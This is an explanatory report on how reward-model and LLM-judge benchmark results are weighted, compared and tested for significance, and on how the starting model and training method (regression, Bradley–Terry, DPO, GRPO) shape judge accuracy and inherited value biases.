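Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the Skywork scalar reward models on 26 million preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they report that their best 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven test sets. One of those earlier models had scored 95.1% on RewardBench, so their best model must have scored higher.

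Scores from different papers are often not comparable. On RewardBench 2, Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 87.9% before they trained it, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 79.5% in Malik and colleagues' ranking. Lai and colleagues' judge compares two answers at a time, so they probably split the benchmark's sets of four answers into pairs, which would raise the score expected from random guessing to 50%.

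The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar reward model, scored 70.9% on RM-Bench according to Chen and colleagues and 75.4% according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues. This 4.5-point gap is larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to a new training method.

### Weighting inside a benchmark

The largest RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, is an example of how category weights affect a result. Chen and colleagues report its RewardBench accuracy before and after its two training stages, distillation and reinforcement learning.

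| Category | Pairs | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.8% | 95.3% | −0.5 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 74.3% | 83.1% | +8.8 |
| Safety | 740 | 86.8% | 91.9% | +5.1 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 86.3% | 95.2% | +8.9 |

The benchmark's own rule gives each category a quarter of the weight:

$$\frac{-0.5+8.8+5.1+8.9}{4}=5.6$$

Pooling all the pairs instead gives each category a weight proportional to its size:

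$$\frac{358(-0.5)+456(8.8)+740(5.1)+1431(8.9)}{2985}=6.8$$

The pooled gain is larger because almost half the pairs are in Reasoning, where the judge improved most. The pair counts used here come from Lambert and colleagues. The appendix to RM-R1 lists 740 pairs for Reasoning and 1,431 for Safety, apparently by mistake. Those counts would make the pooled gain 5.9.

The figure of 6.8 is approximate because Lambert and colleagues give math and code equal weight in the Reasoning score, so each math pair counts 2.2 times as much as each code pair. Across the whole benchmark, one Chat pair counts 5.5 times as much as one code pair.

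Pooling can also make a gain look smaller. J1-Llama-8B, the smaller J1 judge, gained 0.2 points over its starting model on Chat, 34.2 on Chat Hard, 21.2 on Safety and 9.2 on Reasoning. The mean of these four gains is 16.2 points, but the pooled gain is 14.9.

RewardBench's original rule also included a fifth category of older preference datasets, at half the weight of the others. The 8-billion-parameter reward model ArmoRM scored 89.0% with that category included, but its average is 90.8% without it. Later papers usually leave the category out, so new and old RewardBench scores may not be comparable.

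RewardBench 2 weights its domains equally, so small domains count as much as large ones. Ties has only 102 prompts and Precise Instruction Following has 160, but together they make up a third of the score. The Skywork model that scored 84.1% would score 88.7% if every prompt counted equally.

Equal category weights make sense if the categories represent equally important abilities, and they prevent the largest dataset from dominating the score. Pooling makes sense if the mix of pairs resembles the work the judge will do. RewardBench's mix depends mainly on which datasets were available (each of the 164 programming problems appears in six languages, for example), so there is no particular reason to treat its pooled score as the true one.

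### Weighting across benchmarks

The same choice arises when researchers average several benchmarks. Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1-Llama-8B and its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on six test sets. The item counts are theirs, rounded for the larger sets.

| Test set | Items | Starting model | J1-Llama-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 10,200 | 56.4% | 60.3% | 3.9 |
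| PPE Correctness | 12,700 | 54.7% | 59.2% | 4.5 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 69.5% | 85.7% | 16.2 |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 | 54.0% | 73.4% | 19.4 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 32.3% | 42.0% | 9.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 | 30.2% | 48.3% | 18.1 |

The unweighted mean of the gains is 12.0 points. Weighting by the number of items lowers it to 7.6, because the judge improved least on the two largest sets.

The plain mean measures how much the judge improved on a typical test set from this list. The weighted mean reflects how many more items it got right overall, about 2,300 out of 30,500. Neither is the gain a particular user should expect. For someone who wants to predict the votes of chatbot users, the relevant gain is the 3.9 points on PPE Preference.

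Both averages also depend on what counts as one benchmark or one item. Treating the two parts of PPE as one benchmark, as Whitehouse and colleagues do when they refer to five benchmarks, raises the plain mean to 13.5 points. Their 4,000 items for RM-Bench correspond to three comparisons per prompt. Counting all nine comparisons per prompt raises the weighted mean to 10.0, whereas counting each prompt in RM-Bench and PPE Correctness once gives 7.5. Depending on these choices, the same results give average gains ranging from 7.5 to 13.5 points.

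The choice of average can change which model ranks first. Chen and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both take the plain mean of RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. On that mean, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge trained from an R1-distilled model scores 81.5%, and the one trained from an instruct model scores 81.2%. Weighting each benchmark by its number of comparisons puts the judge trained from the instruct model ahead, by about 76.6% to 76.3%, because RMB is the largest of the three.

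J1's average also mixes two ways of scoring. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge must be right in both response orders, while the other sets use a single order. If we average JudgeBench accuracy over the two orders, J1-Llama-8B improves from 54.9% to 57.3%, a gain of 2.4 points instead of 9.7. Most of the reported gain therefore reflects greater consistency between the two orders, which is useful but different from finding the right answer more often.

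The starting model's score also depends on the prompt. Tan and colleagues measured 40.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JudgeBench, compared with 32.3% in the J1 paper. Their prompt told the model to write its own answer before judging, and their scoring rule accepted a tie in one order of the two answers if the model chose correctly in the other. J1's gain over 40.9% would be only about one point. A fair comparison needs the best reasonable prompt for the starting model and the same scoring rule for both models.

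### Points, percentages and chance

J1-Llama-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.5% to 85.7%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 23%, since 16.2 is 23% of 69.5. The error rate fell from 30.5% to 14.3%, a relative reduction of 53%. A reader who sees only "a 23% improvement" might take it to mean 23 percentage points.

None of these figures allows for guessing. A common correction assumes that a judge either knows the answer or picks one at random. If it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses the rest with a success rate of $c$, its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives

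$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

With two answers, $c$ is 0.5, so J1's accuracy on RewardBench corresponds to knowing 71% of the answers, up from 39% for the starting model. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a $k$ of 40% with two answers and 60% with four, as on RewardBench 2. The correction makes benchmarks with different chance levels easier to compare, but it doubles every gain on a two-answer test, so a paper should report the uncorrected scores too.

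Real judges don't fit this model exactly. A judge that favors elaborate style will do worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where that preference is always misleading. A simple rule can also do much better than chance. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably picks the longer answer. It scored only 31% on the programming pairs, so picking the shorter answer would have scored about 69%. J1-Llama-8B scored 53.1% on those pairs, which is better than chance but worse than picking the shorter answer. A table that gives only the chance level would not show that the simple rule did better.

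When a judge has to be right in both orders, chance is 25% only if it guesses independently each time. A judge that guesses at random but keeps the same choice in both orders scores 50%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as their baseline and conclude that most fine-tuned judges do worse than random guessing. But one of those judges, AutoJ, scored 36.6%, well above the 25% expected from independent guesses. For a scalar reward model, whose choice doesn't depend on the order, 50% is the right baseline.

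Claims of improvements "up to" some percentage need the most careful reading. The first version of the RM-R1 paper claimed an advantage of "up to 13.8%" over larger models, and later versions claim up to 4.9% on average. The 4.9% seems to be a relative improvement, because the best judge averaged 81.5% and GPT-4o averaged 77.7%, a gap of 3.8 points, which is 4.9% of GPT-4o's score. Elsewhere in the paper, an advantage of "8.7%" on RM-Bench means 8.7 points.

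Both claims also concern the best of six judges. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a stronger competitor than GPT-4o, averaged 78.8%. The best RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, beat it by 2.7 points. The best judge with 14 billion parameters beat it by 0.8 points, and the best with 7 billion was 4.9 points behind. The "up to" figures therefore come from a larger model than someone choosing a small one would use.

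### Standard errors and paired tests

A benchmark is only a sample of the questions that a judge might face. If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of such samples give an accuracy within two standard errors of the judge's true accuracy on questions of that kind. For J1-Llama-8B on JudgeBench, $p$ is 0.42 and $n$ is 350, so the standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 47%. On RewardBench, pooling all 2,985 pairs would give a standard error of 0.6 points. The official score gives extra weight to the smaller categories, which raises the standard error to 0.7 points. The standard error on Chat Hard alone is 1.9 points.

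The formula assumes independent pairs, but PPE Correctness has five pairs for each prompt. A judge that misunderstands a prompt will probably get several of that prompt's pairs wrong. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For five pairs and a correlation of 0.25, it is 1.4 times as large. RM-Bench has the same problem, with nine comparisons per prompt.

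Two judges tested on the same pairs need a paired test. They tend to find the same pairs easy, so treating their scores as separate samples usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which one judge is right and the other is wrong. If the new judge alone is right on $b$ pairs and the old judge alone is right on $c$, then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

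A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the judges were equally good.

In J1, the reward for judging a pair correctly in both orders raised JudgeBench accuracy from 42.0% (147 pairs) to 45.4% (159 pairs). Treated as separate samples, the two scores differ by 3.4 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is weak evidence of improvement. The result of a paired test depends on how many pairs the new judge gained and how many it lost. If it gained 21 and lost 9, $z$ is 2.2 and the improvement is probably real. If it gained 36 and lost 24, $z$ is only 1.5. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the verdict on every pair.

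A bootstrap is simpler for a score that averages categories. The researcher randomly draws prompts with replacement within each category, keeping all the pairs from a prompt together, and recalculates the difference between the judges' scores. The standard deviation of the differences over a few thousand repetitions estimates the standard error.

### Variation between training runs

A standard error for the test set treats the trained judge as fixed. Training the same model again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different judge, and a larger benchmark would not reduce that variation. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and a researcher averages $R$ runs, the total uncertainty is

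$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}}$$

Whitehouse and colleagues report no repeated runs, but they trained eight versions of the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge with small changes to the reward, prompt, output format or training penalties. The standard deviation of the eight versions' scores roughly estimates the variation between runs. It may be too high, because some of the changes probably had real effects.

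| Test set | Standard error of J1-Llama-8B's score, in points | Standard deviation across the eight versions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.4 |
| RewardBench | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RM-Bench | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.0 |
| JudgeBench | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The lower end of each range assumes all comparisons are independent, and the upper end treats all comparisons on the same prompt as a single comparison.

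J1's gains over its starting model, 16 points on RewardBench and 19 on RM-Bench, are far too large to be noise, but a difference of one or two points between recipes could be. If scores on RM-Bench vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, that variation alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging three runs of each recipe would reduce it to 0.8.

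Reporting the best of several versions also biases the score upward. The main J1 recipe scores 73.4% on RM-Bench, the highest of the eight versions. Their average is 71.6%, and some of the 1.8-point difference may be luck.

How the judgment is generated also affects the score. With the same weights, the pointwise J1 judge scored 53.8% on PPE Correctness when it always chose the most likely next token and 55.8% when it sampled its tokens at random.

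### A reporting template

The template below, filled in for J1-Llama-8B on JudgeBench, lists the details a reader needs to interpret one benchmark result. A paper that averages several benchmarks should give these details for each one, followed by the weights used in the average.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge and starting model | J1-Llama-8B, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Test set and size | JudgeBench, 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers |
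| What counts as correct | The right verdict in both orders |
| Chance level | 25% for independent coin flips, 50% for a consistent guesser |
| Averaging rule | All pairs pooled |
| Accuracy before and after | 32.3% and 42.0% |
| Gain | 9.7 points, or 34 pairs |
| Gain with the two orders averaged | 2.4 points |
| Pairs gained and lost | Not reported |
| Standard error of the gain | 3.6 points if the scores are treated as separate samples |
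| Training runs | One reported |
| Choice of checkpoint | Highest RewardBench accuracy |
| Text generation | Most likely token at each step |

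## How much the starting model decides

Researchers often compare reward models trained with a new method to older ones that started from weaker language models, as Jiao and colleagues did with their branch-and-rethink judges and RM-R1. The difference in scores then reflects both the method and the starting model, and separating the two effects takes at least four training runs.

### A two-by-two table

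Suppose a team trains each of two starting models, A and B, twice on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. The accuracies below are invented.

| | SFT | RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Model B | 76% | 84% | 8 points |
| Gain from using B | 6 points | 10 points | |

The effect of the method is the average gain from RL, which is 6 points. The effect of the model is the average gain from using B, which is 8 points. The interaction is the amount by which the gain from RL differs between the two models:

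$$\text{interaction}=(y_{B,\text{RL}}-y_{B,\text{SFT}})-(y_{A,\text{RL}}-y_{A,\text{SFT}})=8-4=4$$

If only B were trained with RL and then compared with an older SFT judge built on A, the reported gain would be 14 points. RL accounts for 4 of those points if we switch the method first and 8 if we switch the model first. Because the effect of RL depends on the starting model, there is no single right way to divide the 14 points.

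Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. If repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each average effect in the table has a standard error of $\sigma$, while the interaction has a standard error of $2\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, an interaction of 4 points is only two standard errors from zero.

### Forty starting models, two training methods

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. Half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 started from Llama 3 models. To find out whether this was a good default, the researchers turned 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into scalar reward models.

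The researchers trained each model separately with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and with regression. In regression, the model predicts human ratings of an answer's helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the score. Both methods used the same prompts and answers from HelpSteer2, but different annotations. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each model so that a rate chosen for one would not put another at a disadvantage.

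They then compared the best model in each size group with the Llama 3 model in that group.

| Method | Parameters | Llama 3 model | Best model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Under 3 billion | Llama-3.2-1B, 67.8% | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78.6% | 10.8 | 16% |
| Regression | 3 to 6 billion | Llama-3.2-3B, 77.7% | Qwen2.5-3B, 80.8% | 3.1 | 4% |
| Regression | Over 6 billion | Llama-3.1-8B, 83.2% | Gemma-2-9B, 88.1% | 4.9 | 6% |
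| Bradley–Terry | Under 3 billion | Llama-3.2-1B, 55.6% | Gemma-2-2B, 69.9% | 14.3 | 26% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3 to 6 billion | Llama-3.2-3B, 56.9% | Qwen2.5-3B, 70.5% | 13.6 | 24% |
| Bradley–Terry | Over 6 billion | Llama-3.1-8B, 68.7% | Qwen2.5-7B, 76.1% | 7.4 | 11% |

Ahrabian and colleagues report these gains as 3% to 14%, which matches the column of points. The top figure overstates Gemma-2-2B's advantage, because the model has 2.6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama-3.2-1B, and was the best of a dozen models in its group. The gains of 4.9 and 7.4 points among models with over 6 billion parameters are a better guide for someone choosing between models of about the same size.

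The method mattered even more than the starting model. Regression averaged 75.6% across the 40 models and Bradley–Terry averaged 62.6%. The average difference between methods accounts for 48% of the variance in all 80 scores, and the average differences between starting models account for 35%. The other 17% is interaction between the two and chance. These shares depend on which models are in the set, and the starting model's share would probably be smaller in a set of similarly sized models.

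Two of the strongest starting models show the interaction clearly:

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | Regression | Gain from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.1% | 86.5% | 10.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 72.3% | 88.1% | 15.8 points |

Qwen is the better choice with one method and Gemma with the other. Across all 40 models, scores under the two methods have a correlation of only 0.37, so a model's rank under one is a poor guide to its rank under the other.

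Part of the reason may be that Bradley–Terry training worked badly here. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with it, and HelpSteer2 is a small dataset. Malik and colleagues trained the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same loss on about 350,000 preference pairs, and their model scored 88.9% on RewardBench, 20 points higher. Changing the data and training settings therefore changed the score more than replacing the Llama model with any other model in the table.

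Trying out 40 models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for a way to choose that took less computation. Many ordinary language-model benchmarks correlated strongly with RewardBench scores, some at 0.8 or higher, but they were much worse at identifying the top few models. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters identified more of the top models. But the researchers fitted the final formula to the same 40 models it ranked, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

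### What each stage of earlier training contributes

How well a model works as a starting point also depends on which stages of training it has already completed. Ahrabian and colleagues examined this with models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, including Tulu 3. The Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 3 checkpoints after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after regression training.

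| Category | Llama, pretrained only | Llama, instruct | Tulu 3 after SFT | Tulu 3 after DPO | Tulu 3, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Chat Hard | 53.7% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 64.7% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| Reasoning | 79.1% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| Average | 72.9% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

The percentages in the paper's text are relative. The instruct model's 14.1% advantage over the pretrained one is 10.3 points, and the 15.5% gain from Tulu's SFT is 11.3 points. Most of the improvement is in Chat Hard and Safety. The later alignment steps then lowered the score by 3% to 5%, or 2.6 points after DPO and 4.0 points by the final checkpoint. Reasoning fell the most, which is odd because the last stage trained the model on math, among other checkable tasks. Ahrabian and colleagues note that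 the Reasoning category is mostly code.

Malik and colleagues did not consistently find that loss when they trained Bradley–Terry models from the same checkpoints. They used preferences collected for Tulu, the Skywork preference data, or both, and tested the models on RewardBench 2.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
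| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 62.5% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.5% | 73.3% |

The final Tulu checkpoint did 1.0 to 1.5 points worse than the SFT checkpoint with either dataset alone, and half a point better with both. Each figure is the best of several runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. The evidence that instruction tuning helps is stronger. With both datasets, the pretrained Llama model reached only 64.9% and the pretrained Qwen model 68.2%.

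The table also shows that the better starting model depends on the training data. Llama leads Qwen by about 6 points when trained on either dataset alone but trails by half a point when trained on both. It trails only because of the small Ties domain, where Qwen scored 87.6% and Llama 76.4%. Without Ties, Llama would lead by 1.8 points. Qwen's advantage in math looks more dependable. Its reward model scored 71.6% in math when trained on both datasets, compared with 69.9% for one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Qwen's instruct models are themselves strong at math.

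All of these are scalar reward models, so applying the results to judges trained by reinforcement learning is an inference. The starting model probably matters for judges too, since a judge also depends on what that model knows. The rankings of particular starting models are less likely to hold for judges, because a judge must write out its reasoning, which a scalar reward model never does. The rankings also did not carry over well between two ways of training a scalar model.

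### RM-R1 from two kinds of starting model

In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained judges from two kinds of starting model at three sizes, which provides some direct evidence about judges. The averages below cover RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The last three columns give the lead, in points, of the judge trained from the R1-distilled model on each benchmark, negative where it trails.

| Parameters | From Qwen-Instruct | From R1-distilled | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
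|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9% | 69.2% | −5.1 | +2.2 | −11.3 |
| 14 billion | 77.8% | 79.6% | +0.7 | +5.4 | −0.7 |
| 32 billion | 81.2% | 81.5% | −0.5 | +4.8 | −3.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, the instruct model is the better starting point by 4.7 points. At 14 billion, the R1-distilled model is better by 1.8 points, because the larger size added 10.4 points for the R1-distilled model and 3.9 for the instruct model. The R1-distilled models score higher on RM-Bench at every size but lower on RMB at every size, so an average with more weight on RMB would favor the instruct models throughout.

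The two branches differ in more than their starting models. Chen and colleagues gave only the instruct branch the extra distillation on explanations of judgments, and used all the pairs for reinforcement learning in the other. They gave the instruct branch the long prompt, which calls for rubrics or a worked solution, and the other branch a short one calling for only an evaluation and a verdict. The learning rates also differed between the branches at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

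The three R1-distilled models differ in their starting model as well as their size. DeepSeek made the 7-billion-parameter version from a Qwen model specialized in math, and the two larger ones from general Qwen models. This may explain much of the reversal. On RM-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained from the R1-distilled model scored higher than its instruct counterpart in math (83.9% to 67.0%) but lower in safety (85.3% to 92.6%). At 14 billion parameters, the judge from the R1-distilled model still had a large lead in math and had caught up in safety.

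A cleaner experiment would give both starting models the same explanations, prompt and pairs, and report each one's accuracy before training. Chen and colleagues do not report that accuracy for the R1-distilled models, so we can't tell which kind of model gained more from reinforcement learning.

### A straight line through three sizes

For the instruct branch, Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after training. They plotted the relative improvement at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, saw a roughly linear rise, and extended the line down to 3 billion and up to 72 billion. They conclude that the results "strongly support a scaling law" in which larger models gain more from the training.

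Three points can't support that much, because a straight line has a slope and an intercept to fit, which leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the error. The correlation between size and improvement would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Extending the line is even riskier. If the line is drawn against the number of parameters and the points scatter around it with an estimated standard deviation of just half a percentage point, the 95% interval at 72 billion parameters would extend about 19 percentage points in each direction.

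The points also come from single runs in one model family, and the improvement reflects both distillation and reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen models did improve more in these runs with this recipe.

Final scores don't rise linearly with model size either. In the instruct branch, adding 7 billion parameters raised the score from 73.9% to 77.8%, and adding another 18 billion raised it by only 3.4 points. In the R1-distilled branch, the same two increases in size raised the score by 10.4 and 1.9 points.

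Chen and colleagues compare their results with Skywork's scalar reward models. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 77.5% and the 27-billion-parameter version 73.8%, but the smaller started from Llama and the larger from Gemma, so the difference could reflect model family as well as size. Malik and colleagues compared sizes within the same family. With both datasets, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 3.3 points for Llama-Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu after SFT. A good choice of starting model can apparently make up for a tenfold difference in size. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model scored 72.2%, less than the 73.3% from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the team tried fewer settings on the large models.

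### Values that survive the training

A starting model can also pass on preferences that a benchmark score would not show. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma by having them score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

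The researchers measured the difference using psychology word lists for two kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family"). Over 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words on average, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

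Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. If $p$ is the probability that a Gemma model gives to a one-word answer and $q$ is the probability that a Llama model gives to it, they score the word by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

The logarithms show which model gives the word a higher probability, and the factor in front keeps the score near zero for words that neither model would use. A word that goes from one chance in a billion to one in ten million becomes 100 times as likely, but its score is still practically zero. Among the about 85,500 tokens shared by the small instruct versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma instruct models tested. A separate comparison of word rankings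 found the same split between agency and communion in the pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning.

A controlled test compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, both trained as scalar reward models with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between their values narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, the two became close after about 100,000 pairs. A Qwen model favored communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap from Llama remained after 100,000 pairs. J1 was trained on 22,000 pairs and RM-R1 on about 73,000, so similar leanings could well persist in those judges, though this experiment covered only scalar models. The test also used one-word answers, which are far from what a reward model normally scores, and the results don't show how often such a leaning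 would change the choice between two full answers.

Other biases seem to come from the preference data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from a Reddit forum for legal advice. They compared two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". A model built on Llama 2 7B preferred the first in 90% of cases, where an unbiased one would average 50%. All seven language models they tried as starting points, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, showed strong gender and racial biases after this training. Kumar and colleagues infer from this that the models learned the bias from the preference data. This is plausible, but the seven models were also pretrained on much the same kind of text, which could partly explain a shared bias.

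### A preference for the family's own answers

Reward models also slightly favor answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Since one family's answers may rank high simply because they are better, the researchers compared how the different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

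A reward model that favors answers from its own starting model can distort a comparison of starting models. A Qwen-based reward model gets a small advantage unrelated to its judgment if Qwen wrote many of the better answers in a test set, and a handicap if Qwen wrote many of the worse ones. Most of RewardBench 2 uses answers from many different models, partly for this reason. JudgeBench avoids the problem because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair.

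## What reinforcement learning adds when the starting model is held fixed

A judge's gain over its starting model can come from reinforcement learning, but it can also come from new labels, a new prompt and sometimes reasoning copied from a stronger model. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to train the same model on the same pairs by another method. Few have done so, and each comparison differs in something besides the training method.

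### Judgments written before training or during it

The closest alternative to GRPO is offline preference training. Researchers collect judgments in advance, pair correct ones with incorrect ones, and use DPO to make the correct ones more likely relative to the incorrect ones. GRPO is an online method in which the judge generates new judgments throughout training, so each update addresses mistakes it still makes.

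Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's training pairs for J1, partly to compare the two approaches. EvalPlanner's 8-billion-parameter Llama judge went through two rounds of DPO on those pairs, and J1 went through GRPO. The table also includes a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning but not as a judge. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Untrained | R1-distilled | EvalPlanner | J1 |
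|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 73.7 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Mean | 49.5 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 61.5 |

EvalPlanner's offline training raised the average score by 6.3 points over the untrained model, and J1 gained another 5.6. However, EvalPlanner scored slightly below the untrained model on JudgeBench and both parts of PPE, while J1 improved on every test.

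The difference between the two judges' prompts doesn't explain J1's lead. EvalPlanner plans its evaluation before carrying it out, but when Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with a similar planning prompt, J1 still beat EvalPlanner on all six test sets, by 2.8 to 14.1 points.

EvalPlanner, however, was more consistent than J1, changing its verdict on 25.7% of the PPE Correctness pairs when the answers swapped places, compared with 36.8% for J1. J1 leads on that test by 6.2 points when the answers are shown in a single order, but by only 1.8 when a judge has to be right in both orders. The lead is also smaller for larger models. At 70 billion parameters, J1 beat EvalPlanner by an average of 1.8 points but trailed it slightly on RewardBench.

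Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 and the R1-distilled model share a base model, and that J1 outperforms the R1-distilled model by a large margin on every benchmark. At 8 billion parameters, however, J1 leads by only 0.9 and 0.8 points on the two parts of PPE. At that size, general reasoning training with no practice at judging did almost as well on PPE as reinforcement learning on judgments, but much worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

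Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared offline and online training after a shared first step in *Think-J*. They selected 707 difficult pairs, had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning about them, and trained each model to imitate it. They then continued training on HelpSteer2 preferences, for a total of about 9,800 pairs.

For the offline version, they also trained a critic, a model that writes reasoning to fit a given verdict. If the judge got a pair wrong, the critic's argument for the right verdict became the better example. If the judge was right, the critic's argument for the wrong verdict became the worse example. The training loss combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better examples. The online version used GRPO. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

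| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Imitation of R1 on 707 pairs | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Imitation, then offline | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

On RewardBench, GRPO led by 0.9 points with Llama and 2.0 with Qwen, which is close to J1's 2.7-point lead over EvalPlanner. The Llama difference is small enough to be due to chance. J1's other results suggest that RewardBench may understate the advantage of online training, but Huang and colleagues compared the two versions only on that benchmark.

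Online training can also produce a worse judge than imitation alone, as it did for Llama, which scored only 73.2% with PPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the extra model that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward, which they think makes training less stable. For Qwen, their paper reports identical scores in every category for PPO and for supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

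### Imitation and self-training

GRPO has its largest advantage in creative writing. Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several ways to reason about pairs of stories and predict which one a larger reference model preferred.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Agreement with the reference model |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Self-training | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

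Self-training here means STaR, in which the model writes judgments and is then trained on those that reach the right verdict. With 1,000 validation pairs, each score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so the 18.5-point gap between GRPO and distillation is far too large to be sampling error.

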